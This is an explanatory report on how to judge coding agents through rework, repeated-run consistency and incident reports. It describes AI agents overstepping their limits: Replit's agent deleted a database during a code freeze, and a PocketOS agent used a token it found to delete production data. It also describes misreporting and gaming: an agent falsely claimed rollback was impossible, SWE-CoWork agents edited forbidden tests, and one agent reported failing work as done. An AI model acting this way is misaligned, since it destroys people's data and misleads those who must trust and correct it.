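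METR doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. But some of the study's conditions favoured the models, since METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests and removed stray debugging files beforehand.

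The models are now old, and the tasks were small, with human fixes changing an average of 17 lines. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) used 18 issues that had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the human fixes averaged more than 500 lines. Large changes leave more room for faults, so the amount of rework on them could be quite different.

### Hours to ship

AkitaOnRails, the blogger who found Opus's work under DeepSeek's name, ranks models partly by how much repair their output needs. In the May 2026 round, 24 models each built a small chat application from the same prompt. AkitaOnRails scored the results out of 100 on eight criteria and sorted them into four tiers:

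- Tier A (80 or more) can ship as it is or after less than 30 minutes of repair.
- Tier B (60 to 79) needs one or two hours.
- Tier C (40 to 59) needs major rework.
- Tier D (below 40) belongs in the bin.

Seven models reached tier A, led by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with 97. The hours are estimates based on score tiers, not timings, so they can be misleading for individual faults. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 78. DeepSeek's application failed at the first request because it used an incomplete model name, which takes a moment to correct. Sonnet's application sometimes returned an empty answer without any error, and its own tests treated this as correct, so its fault is much more likely to reach users.

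In the May post, AkitaOnRails also chooses a lower-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 83, for daily work because it behaves more directly, while version 4.7 sometimes cuts corners to save tokens. Rework on one finished project doesn't measure how pleasant or tiring an agent is to supervise.

In July, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* warned against relying much on the ranking of the top models. Nearly every model had only one run, and all scores above 90 belong in the same group. Claude Fable 5 scored 94 on its first run and 93 on its second, with different defects each time. A second review of GPT-5.5's unchanged project found several faults that the first had missed and lowered its score from 96 to 85, a drop larger than the whole spread of the top group. For decisions with money at stake, AkitaOnRails advises developers to run their own tasks more than once, review the results blind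 and measure the human work that remains.

### Blocking faults and unfinished assignments

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades unfinished work more strictly. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blocking", and a change that fails any of them scores zero, whatever its other merits. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition sells its own model, SWE-2, which scored 50.0% on the previous version and 23.9% on this one, so the stricter test does not appear designed to favor it.

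Under this gate, an incomplete model name that stops the application from working could fail a blocking criterion and score zero, even though it takes only a moment to fix. Fullscript's hours-based score for work already done would give most of the credit. The zero makes sense if the agent merges its own changes, because a one-word fault can then take down the whole application. If a developer will test and finish the work anyway, the hours-based score is more informative.

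The blocking criteria cover both correctness and design, so a zero means a maintainer wouldn't merge the change, not that the change would do great harm. As with Fullscript's test, the average also doesn't show how many changes scored zero.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) shows a still wider gap between partial and finished work. It places agents in a simulated software company, where each of the 101 assignments starts with a short briefing and the agent has to get the remaining requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 8 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 finished 7.

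An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass, and the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines on average. Under such a strict rule, completion rates on large tasks tend to be low even when agents get most of the work right. For example, an agent that gets each of 20 independent requirements right 90% of the time will complete only 12% of its assignments. The low completion rate therefore shows that nearly every assignment needed more work, but it doesn't measure how much.

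When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the full requirements at the start, its share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments than before. Missing information therefore wasn't the main obstacle to finishing them.

The agents' reports are more worrying than the completion rate. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, and 255 of them, or 31%, failed their tests. If an agent admits that a third of the work is missing, the developer knows what to repair. If it says everything is finished, the developer has to check all 826 to find the 255. (A language model played the colleagues, and real ones might have noticed more or asked for progress reports.)

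### Whether either count predicts severe failure

A tool call that the harness rejects uses some time and tokens but usually changes nothing, so a model could make dozens of these errors without endangering any data. Deleting a database requires a call that succeeds, so there is no direct reason to expect a model with more tool-calling errors to fail severely more often.

Tool-calling errors could plausibly contribute to severe failures indirectly. Heule and Katz suspect that errors piling up in the prompt may lead to worse decisions, and an agent that keeps meeting obstacles has more occasions to override a safeguard. Snorkel's analysis connects errors with failed tasks but didn't cover damage outside the task. Failed tasks are a poor proxy for that damage, since most just leave the developer with work to do.

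Like velimattiv's cost totals, rework counts leave out faults that nobody notices. The worst change in a comparison can therefore have the least rework until someone discovers its fault.

The JetBrains results show that a model can write cleaner code but have less safe habits. In a wider test, Plantenberg and Damonte found that Opus 4.7 wrote the tidiest changes of four models but ended 23.6% of its runs without executing any check. GPT-5.5 wrote more redundant code but ran a check every time. Someone measuring rework would probably favour Opus, though hidden faults might be a reason to favour GPT-5.5. But Opus was no less successful when it skipped checks. In the comparison with Gemini, it solved 68 of the 123 tasks it left unchecked (55%) and 199 of the other 400 (50%), perhaps because it skipped checks on easier tasks.

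A more promising approach is to count actions that succeeded but went beyond the request. In *SWE-CoWork*, 94 assignments prohibited changes to existing tests, and according to Cornelißen, agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of them. *SWEeper-Bench* separately records whether an agent breaks features that already worked. Grok 4.6 broke none, while Qwen 3.8 Flash broke some in 2.5% of tasks, although their overall pass rates were nearly the same.

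Harmless oversteps are common enough to turn up in a modest number of runs, and the same kind of overreach could do real damage if the agent had more access. A developer can find them by searching the log for deleted files, edits outside the task, changes to tests and options that override a warning. It's still a guess that models with more harmless oversteps also cause more disasters, but it's better founded than a guess based on the number of failed calls.

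## Repeated-run experiments on average score and consistency

Researchers can't tell from the log of a single run whether an agent would do the same again, so they give it the same task several times from the same starting point. These experiments measure consistency, meaning how similar the results are, which can differ widely between models with equal average scores. However, consistency is a poor guide to how bad the worst result is, because an agent can make the same serious mistake every time.

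### At least one success or nothing but successes

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) because a company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Programmers with good tests can throw away failed attempts, so pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) suits them better.

If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then:

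pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 70% success rate has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all five. A developer who runs it once and uses the result still has a 70% chance of success.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power gives 16.8%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because the fifth power rises more when the observed success rate is too high by chance than it falls when the rate is too low by the same amount.

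### Why repeated runs tend to agree

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) explains that the formulas apply to one task at a time because each task has its own success rate. Applying them to an average over many tasks gives badly wrong answers.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses, ten times per setting, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In one harness, Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of tasks per run. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved 99.4% of tasks at least once in five runs and 10.3% all five times. The actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, because Devstral-2 solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

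Developers don't know how often an agent solves a particular task, so a first failure suggests to them that the agent may not be able to do it, and a second failure becomes more likely from their point of view. If a developer knew that the agent solves the task 20% of the time, one failure wouldn't change the chance that the next run fails. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't by themselves make the runs of one task dependent on each other.

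The same problem, such as a bad instruction file or an overloaded server, can also affect several runs, and an early run may change a test database that later runs use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points. Five runs on one afternoon may therefore agree more closely than five runs spread over a month.

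Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, but developers can't remove the remaining variation by setting it to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found no reliable reduction in the spread between runs at zero temperature. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different solutions. With one model, the spread stayed the same but the success rate dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%.

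### Two leading models with the same average

*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, published in November 2026, has the most detailed results on the consistency of current coding models. Seventeen engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects. The median request is 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for leading models, then ran seven models five times on each task.

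Each task has a list of weighted criteria, most of them automatic tests, and a run's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. If the run fails a gate, its score drops to zero. Failing a "blocker", a property the task's author considers essential, caps the score, so a change that meets 85% of the criteria might score 60%.

The two best models compare as follows:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
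|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |
| Average standard deviation within a task | 13.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Runs capped by a blocker | 62 (12.4%) | 42 (8.4%) |
| Runs zeroed by a gate | 11 (2.2%) | 12 (2.4%) |

Opus's lead in average score is not statistically significant (95% interval: −1.4 to 9.7 points). Opus scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41. But Astra's scores varied about half as much as Opus's across runs of the same task. Of the tasks on which Astra earned full credit at least once, it did so in all five runs on 42%, compared with 19% for Opus.

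Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus suits people who can run several attempts and check them, and that people who need a single attempt to be right would value Astra's reliability. The advice about Opus follows from the results, but the advice about Astra is doubtful. Opus earns full credit on a single run slightly more often than Astra, so these results give a developer with one attempt at an unfamiliar task no reason to prefer Astra. Astra's consistency is more useful to someone who repeatedly gives an agent similar jobs, because its past results predict the next one better than Opus's do.

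A model can have a steady overall score and still be inconsistent on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied more between runs of the same task than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, yet its score for the whole benchmark was the most stable of the seven. Its good and bad runs cancelled out across 100 tasks, which can't happen for a developer with only one task.

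The results also leave out some failures. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and replaced runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. They report none for Astra. A developer would count these unfinished runs as failures. If Opus's 27 had been scored as zeros, its average would have been about 64%, level with Astra's, and its results would have varied even more.

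### What the caps and gates caught

Astra had fewer capped runs than Opus, but it broke gates about as often. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates, so each model had 70 runs in which it could break one. Opus did so in 11 of them and Astra in 12, or about one in six for both. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they are no evidence that the more consistent one is safer.

Some of the rule-breaking was consistent across runs. One task concerned what happens when a user cancels a job in a program that manages queues of background jobs. Opus scored zero in all five runs, which accounts for nearly half of its zeros, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Opus's standard deviation on that task was also zero, so measuring variation alone would rank one of its worst tasks among its best.

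Gates affect the scores of strong models most. Without the gate, Opus's zeroed runs would have averaged 43%, so some would have looked like useful partial solutions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's zeroed runs would have scored almost nothing. Over the whole benchmark, caps and gates lowered Opus's average by 3.7 points and Astra's by 2.9 without changing the ranking.

The gates cover requirements such as leaving the project's tests alone and keeping them passing, and the agents worked offline in containers with no live data to destroy, so failing a gate was not a disaster. The runs date from early October 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

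### How often a success repeats in other coding tests

Inconsistent results are common in other kinds of coding work too. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganising code. Many models solved only a third to a half as many tasks in all three runs as they did in at least one.

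Models with similar averages again differed in how often they repeated a success:

| Model and harness | Average success rate | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

Opus 4.6's average score is about 3 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, a difference that could be chance, but its share of tasks solved on every run is 8.5 points higher. A developer who looked only at the averages might choose Sonnet for its price and then be surprised by how often it fails at tasks it has solved before.

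A high score for succeeding at least once can also hide inconsistency. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) of 96.5% but a pass^3 (success in all three) of 77.1%. That test had only 17 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A coding agent can meet different requirements each time it runs, even when its total score barely changes. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested Qwen3.7-Max three times on 43 requests for changes to large company codebases. The agent scored 66.7, 65.4 and 65.4 out of 100, but it met 68.4% of the individual requirements at least once and only 33.2% all three times. Scores varied about 3.7 times as much between runs as when judges regraded the same code, so inconsistent grading can't explain most of the variation.

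### Ninety attempts at one application

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) studied 90 runs that each built the same web application from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team posts and sorts notes about its recent work. Each of 14 features earned three points if it worked on the first try, two if one corrective prompt fixed it, and one if it never worked, for a maximum of 42.

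The three Claude models in the study averaged 40.7, 41.0 and 41.3 points, but they differed widely in what worked the first time. The most common fault was in Docker, a system for packaging an application so that it runs on any machine, and it occurred on the first attempt in 44% of all runs. At the same reasoning effort setting, the Docker version worked immediately in 5 of 26 runs by Opus 4.6 and 18 of 24 by Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7's applications were less reliable when started on the developer's own computer, failing at first in 10 of 24 runs, compared with 1 of 26 for Opus 4.6.

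These changes barely affect the totals because a fault that one prompt can fix lowers the score by only one point. A developer who has to notice the fault, report it and wait for a repair may care about it much more than a one-point deduction suggests.

Developers may be able to make an agent more consistent without changing the model. When Mehta raised Opus 4.7's reasoning effort from "High" to "xHigh", the share of runs with no faults on the first try rose from 28% to 89%. Across 18 runs at each setting, the total number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The median cost rose by between 9% and 29%, depending on the setup. Giving the agent a tool for testing the application in a browser added more to the cost than raising the reasoning effort did, and brought no clear improvement.

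The gain did not hold for every prompt. When the prompt included a paragraph asking for a polished design, only one of six runs at the higher setting was free of faults at first. The study also used only one application and one human grader, and it compared effort levels on only one model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A model's total scores can be consistent even when one run has a severe failure. One Opus 4.7 run produced an application that lost data when it restarted, and corrective prompts didn't fix the problem. The application lost only two points for this, and no Opus 4.7 run scored below 39, so its total still looked excellent. A team would notice a failed Docker build immediately but might not discover that its board loses data until the notes are gone.

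### Reliability beyond coding

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, asked more generally whether AI agents are becoming more reliable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, neither about coding. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and combining them. In τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers, and the team used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The agents attempted every task five times.

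The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that could do.

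For a single task, the consistency of outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula compares the variation between runs, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value of 0.25, which occurs when half the runs succeed. With five runs, the possible scores are:

| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

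An agent that always fails therefore gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, explains the correction.)

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

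The apparent size of the improvement depends partly on the scale. The tracker's overall reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Even the weakest agent scores well on robustness, which leaves less room to improve. But outcome consistency, the part closest to what developers see when they repeat a task, also remained low when measured separately.

Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful because two equally accurate models can fail differently. One may always fail on the same kinds of task, which a developer can plan around, while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for a model capable enough never to fail, but no current model comes close.

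The tracker's figures support the decision to leave safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three dimensions. All but one of the 15 agents score at least 0.90 for safety, so including it would have raised almost every agent's total by a similar amount.

The exception is the least accurate agent, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks. Its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents, mainly because it failed so regularly. Anyone ranking the agents by outcome consistency would have placed it fifth, even though it had the lowest safety score and broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, according to the language model that judged them.

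Rabanser and colleagues credit human review, which makes an inconsistent suggestion annoying instead of dangerous, with making coding assistants popular despite their imperfect reliability.

### The same wrong patch five times

An agent can be consistent and still be useless. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve the quality of code without changing what it does, GPT-4.1 in one harness scored 0.0 in all five rounds. A wrong change that looks right is more dangerous because it is harder to notice than a score of zero, and *Confident and Wrong* found many such changes.

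Llama 4 got all five of its submitted changes wrong on 33 of the 50 tasks, compared with 19 for GPT-5. The wrong changes to a given task closely resembled each other, whereas random mistakes would have differed. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical changes score 1, GPT-5's wrong changes to the same task averaged 0.85, compared with 0.53 for changes to unrelated tasks.

One task came from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy silently converted one kind of data into another type, and the correct solution removed the conversion by changing four lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the task was to keep the conversion and add a warning. It made this mistake in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the task the same way in all five of its runs, but took only seven steps. A developer comparing either model's five results might have taken their agreement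 as a sign that they were right.

For nearly every task and model, either all five runs succeeded or none did. Llama 4 succeeded in only 18% of its runs, but Princeton's formula would give a perfect consistency score of 1.00 to each of the 33 tasks where all five of its changes were wrong. Those tasks alone would bring its outcome consistency to at least 0.66. The study borrows a distinction from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives the same result each time, even if it is wrong, and valid if that result is correct.

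More careful instructions made little difference. When GPT-5 was prompted to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, its success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%.

Trying a different model is more promising than rerunning the same one. Across the sixteen tasks, five confident wrong changes came from only one of the four models, so another model's answer could have exposed the mistake, or at least shown that the request was ambiguous. Rerunning the same model would only have produced more agreement. Even developers who already have a favourite therefore have a good reason to compare models head-to-head. Such comparisons have limits, though, because eight of the tasks went unsolved by every model in every run.

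The models also differed in how visibly they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a change in only 70% of its runs, the lowest share of the four, yet it solved more tasks than GPT-5. In all five runs of one task, it repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit and never edited a file. Such runs waste money, but the failure is easy to see. Tasks on which all five runs submitted confident wrong changes accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and only 16% of Gemini's. A developer who prefers the model that fails less badly might choose Gemini here, although its number of steps varied more from run to run than GPT-5's.

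These wrong changes did no damage because they were made in sealed containers and the benchmark's tests caught them. But the same pattern could occur with a severe failure. Suppose a developer asks two models to reorganise a customer database, five times each on a copy. The first model writes tidy code that deletes the customers' phone numbers in every run. The second model's code ranges from elegant to clumsy but never loses data. The first model has lower variance, but its worst result is far worse.

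A consistent fault is at least easier to catch, because a single test will produce it. A developer who checks the phone numbers after the first run will see the problem and won't run the first model on the real database. A model that deletes the numbers once in 200 runs would probably pass all five tests and look as consistent as one that never deletes them.

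## Reports of severe failures and their effect on trust

Severe failures are usually too rare to turn up in small experiments, so developers mostly hear about them from the people affected, directly or through the news. These accounts are good evidence of how a failure happened, but they don't reliably show which model causes more of them. A developer who drops a model after a single failure may be overreacting or reasoning soundly.

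### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service that builds and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

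When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the rollback worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that include database changes. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, its false answer could have done him more harm than the deletion did.

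Replit had not separated the agent's development work from the production database, and only the agent's instructions enforced the freeze. On 20 July, seconds after Lemkin complained online that he couldn't enforce a freeze, the agent broke it again. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

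### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who blogs as alexeyondata, runs a site with free online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains how Claude Code deleted the platform that held two and a half years of students' work. He was adding a new website to his existing cloud setup with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages in a "state file", and the accident came from a mix-up over that file:

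1. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated his cloud account as empty and began to create a second copy of everything.
2. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone.
3. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive with the old state file. Claude unpacked it in place of the current one, so Terraform's list now named the live system.
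4. Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, as simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev saw this and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automatic backups, because Amazon's cloud service, AWS, removes those along with the database. AWS still had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it after 24 hours. To get a quick answer from the support team, he had to take out a contract that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

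In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had set Claude Code to act without asking permission. He also had no deletion protection and no backup independent of the database. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the old setup, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its database. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent's instructions prohibited guessing and running unrequested destructive git commands. These rules didn't mention cloud storage, but they couldn't be read as permission to delete it.

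The agent ran into a problem with a login credential. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April, three days after the deletion, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

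Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to his whole account. He says Railway offered no way to restrict it. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, though the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

Railway also gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it didn't give programs using its API (the interface for software) any time to do so. This difference was already known, because a customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, and in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) an employee explains that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48 hours to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

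### The model's part and the setup's part

If Crane's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent's request would have deleted nothing. The database would also have survived that day if the agent had stopped and asked about the credential. Blaming only the model or only the permissions therefore leaves out one of the causes.

The model's share of the blame differs between the cases, however. Crane's agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a token nobody had given it for the task. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction. Grigorev's agent made a serious mistake with the state file, but Grigorev watched it propose the destructive command and didn't object. A list of incidents might record "agent deleted production database" for all three, although the first two are much stronger evidence against the agent.

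Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for an explanation and received something like a confession. Crane treats his agent's reply as proof that it knew its rules. But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation, and it may not describe what caused the earlier action. Replit's agent had also wrongly sounded certain that a rollback was impossible.

The people involved in a failure sometimes disagree about whether AI was a cause. In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their costs went down. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter blamed Amazon's Kiro agent. According to the report, engineers had let the agent make changes, and its decision to "delete and recreate the environment" caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls and said the same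 thing "could occur with any developer tool or manual action", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Both accounts can be true. Broad access may have allowed the deletion, and Kiro may have chosen a drastic solution that a careful engineer would have avoided. To judge the model, a developer would need to know how often other agents, or people, make the same choice with the same access.

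### What incident reports leave out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. Neither this count nor the GitHub reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs there were.

Without that number, a list of incidents partly reflects how much each model is used. Suppose two models both fail severely in 0.5% of tasks. Developers who give the first model 1,000 tasks can expect about five severe failures, while those who give the second 50 tasks have a 78% chance of seeing none. If they see none, the second model will look safer only because it was used less. Claude was involved in both of the 2026 deletions described above, but these two cases can't show whether it is more dangerous than its rivals or just more widely used for this kind of work.

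The number of incident reports about a model depends on the kind of work developers give it as well as the amount. An agent that they keep in a sandbox can't delete a live database, however error-prone it is. If developers trust one model more and so give it more access, there may be more incident reports about it than about a worse model.

Reports also vary in quality, and several may come from one source. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that had followed links out of a test folder and deleted a developer's working files, leaving the project's git history unrecoverable. SC Media UK took the story from TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which was based on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted. The story may well be true, but someone tallying reports carelessly could count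 it as three separate incidents.

How large a loss appears can depend on when the report was written. Crane wrote his about 30 hours after the deletion, when three months of bookings seemed to be gone. Anyone who used it to estimate the damage would have recorded permanent data loss instead of a few days of disruption.

Companies may also revise their own explanations of failures. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal Amazon document that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages. CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting where staff discussed the document. Amazon maintains that only one of the outages involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

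Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends structured incident reporting like that used in aviation, which would make the causes of failures easier to study. A fair comparison of models would also require companies to publish how many runs each model made and what it could access.

Developers can still learn about safeguards from a single report. Railway's API allowed instant deletion, and one case was enough to justify a fix, however rarely agents misused it.

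### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Developers may abandon a model after a bad failure because people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they estimated where US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model also forecast these outcomes.

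In four of the five experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the results of the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither. In the fifth, everyone saw both. The person forecasting was usually the participant. In all five, participants then chose whether the model's or the person's next forecasts would determine their bonus.

People's errors were consistently larger than the model's, by 15% to 29% in predictions about students and by 90% to 97% in predictions about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that compared the groups, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both the model's and the human results, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Those participants still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one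 experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

In all four experiments, participants also became less confident in the model after seeing it make mistakes. The same happened with a person in only one experiment, even though the person's mistakes were larger.

The experiments only partly match a developer's situation, because participants chose between an algorithm and a person, whereas a developer comparing coding models chooses between two algorithms. The same tendency could still lead the developer to favour a rival model they haven't yet seen fail, but the experiments didn't test that.

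A bad forecast cost participants about a dollar at most, so they lost money on average by rejecting the more accurate forecaster. A severe coding failure can cost far more, so developers who reject the model with better average results aren't necessarily making a mistake.

Researchers disagree on what counts as algorithm aversion. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option. Under that definition, developers who abandon a model after it fails aren't showing algorithm aversion if they can't tell whether that model or the alternative is better overall.

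Later work also limits how far the finding applies. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes research that found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people consistently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. It suggests that aversion comes partly from expecting machines to be perfect, so that people take any error as proof of a basic defect. *Adapting to the algorithm* reports that accuracy comparisons promote the use of a decision aid, which is hard to reconcile with the participants who avoided the model even after seeing it perform better.

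The original researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also found a limit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), they conclude that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Developers usually have much more control. After his accident, Grigorev kept using Claude Code with Terraform but began reviewing every plan and running the commands himself.

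### How much one failure should change a developer's mind

The other explanation is that a rare failure really is strong evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it fails severely in 2% of tasks, and a 90% chance that it is fairly safe, with a rate of 0.1%. The developer then gives it 20 tasks. Bayes' rule combines the initial belief with how likely each result would be from a dangerous model and from a safe one:

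chance that the model is dangerous = (0.1 × D) / (0.1 × D + 0.9 × S)

D is the probability of the observed result if the model is dangerous, and S is its probability if the model is safe.

| Result of 20 tasks | D | S | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected rate of severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | | 10% | 0.29% |
| No severe failure | 66.8% | 98.0% | 7% | 0.23% |
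| One severe failure | 27.2% | 2.0% | 61% | 1.25% |

If a model completes twenty tasks without a severe failure, the developer's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10% to about 7%, because a dangerous model would do the same two times in three. If it instead fails severely on one of the twenty, the estimate rises from 10% to about 61%, because a dangerous model is nearly 14 times as likely as a safe one to produce that result. The model would then have to complete about 137 more tasks without a severe failure for the estimate to return to 10%.

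A developer who reacts far more strongly to one disaster than to 20 successes may therefore be reasoning correctly. If a developer loses 40 hours to a severe failure, the expected loss rises from about 7 minutes a task to 30. Switching to a model that still has the original 0.29% rate makes sense unless the first model saves at least 23 minutes a task in other ways.

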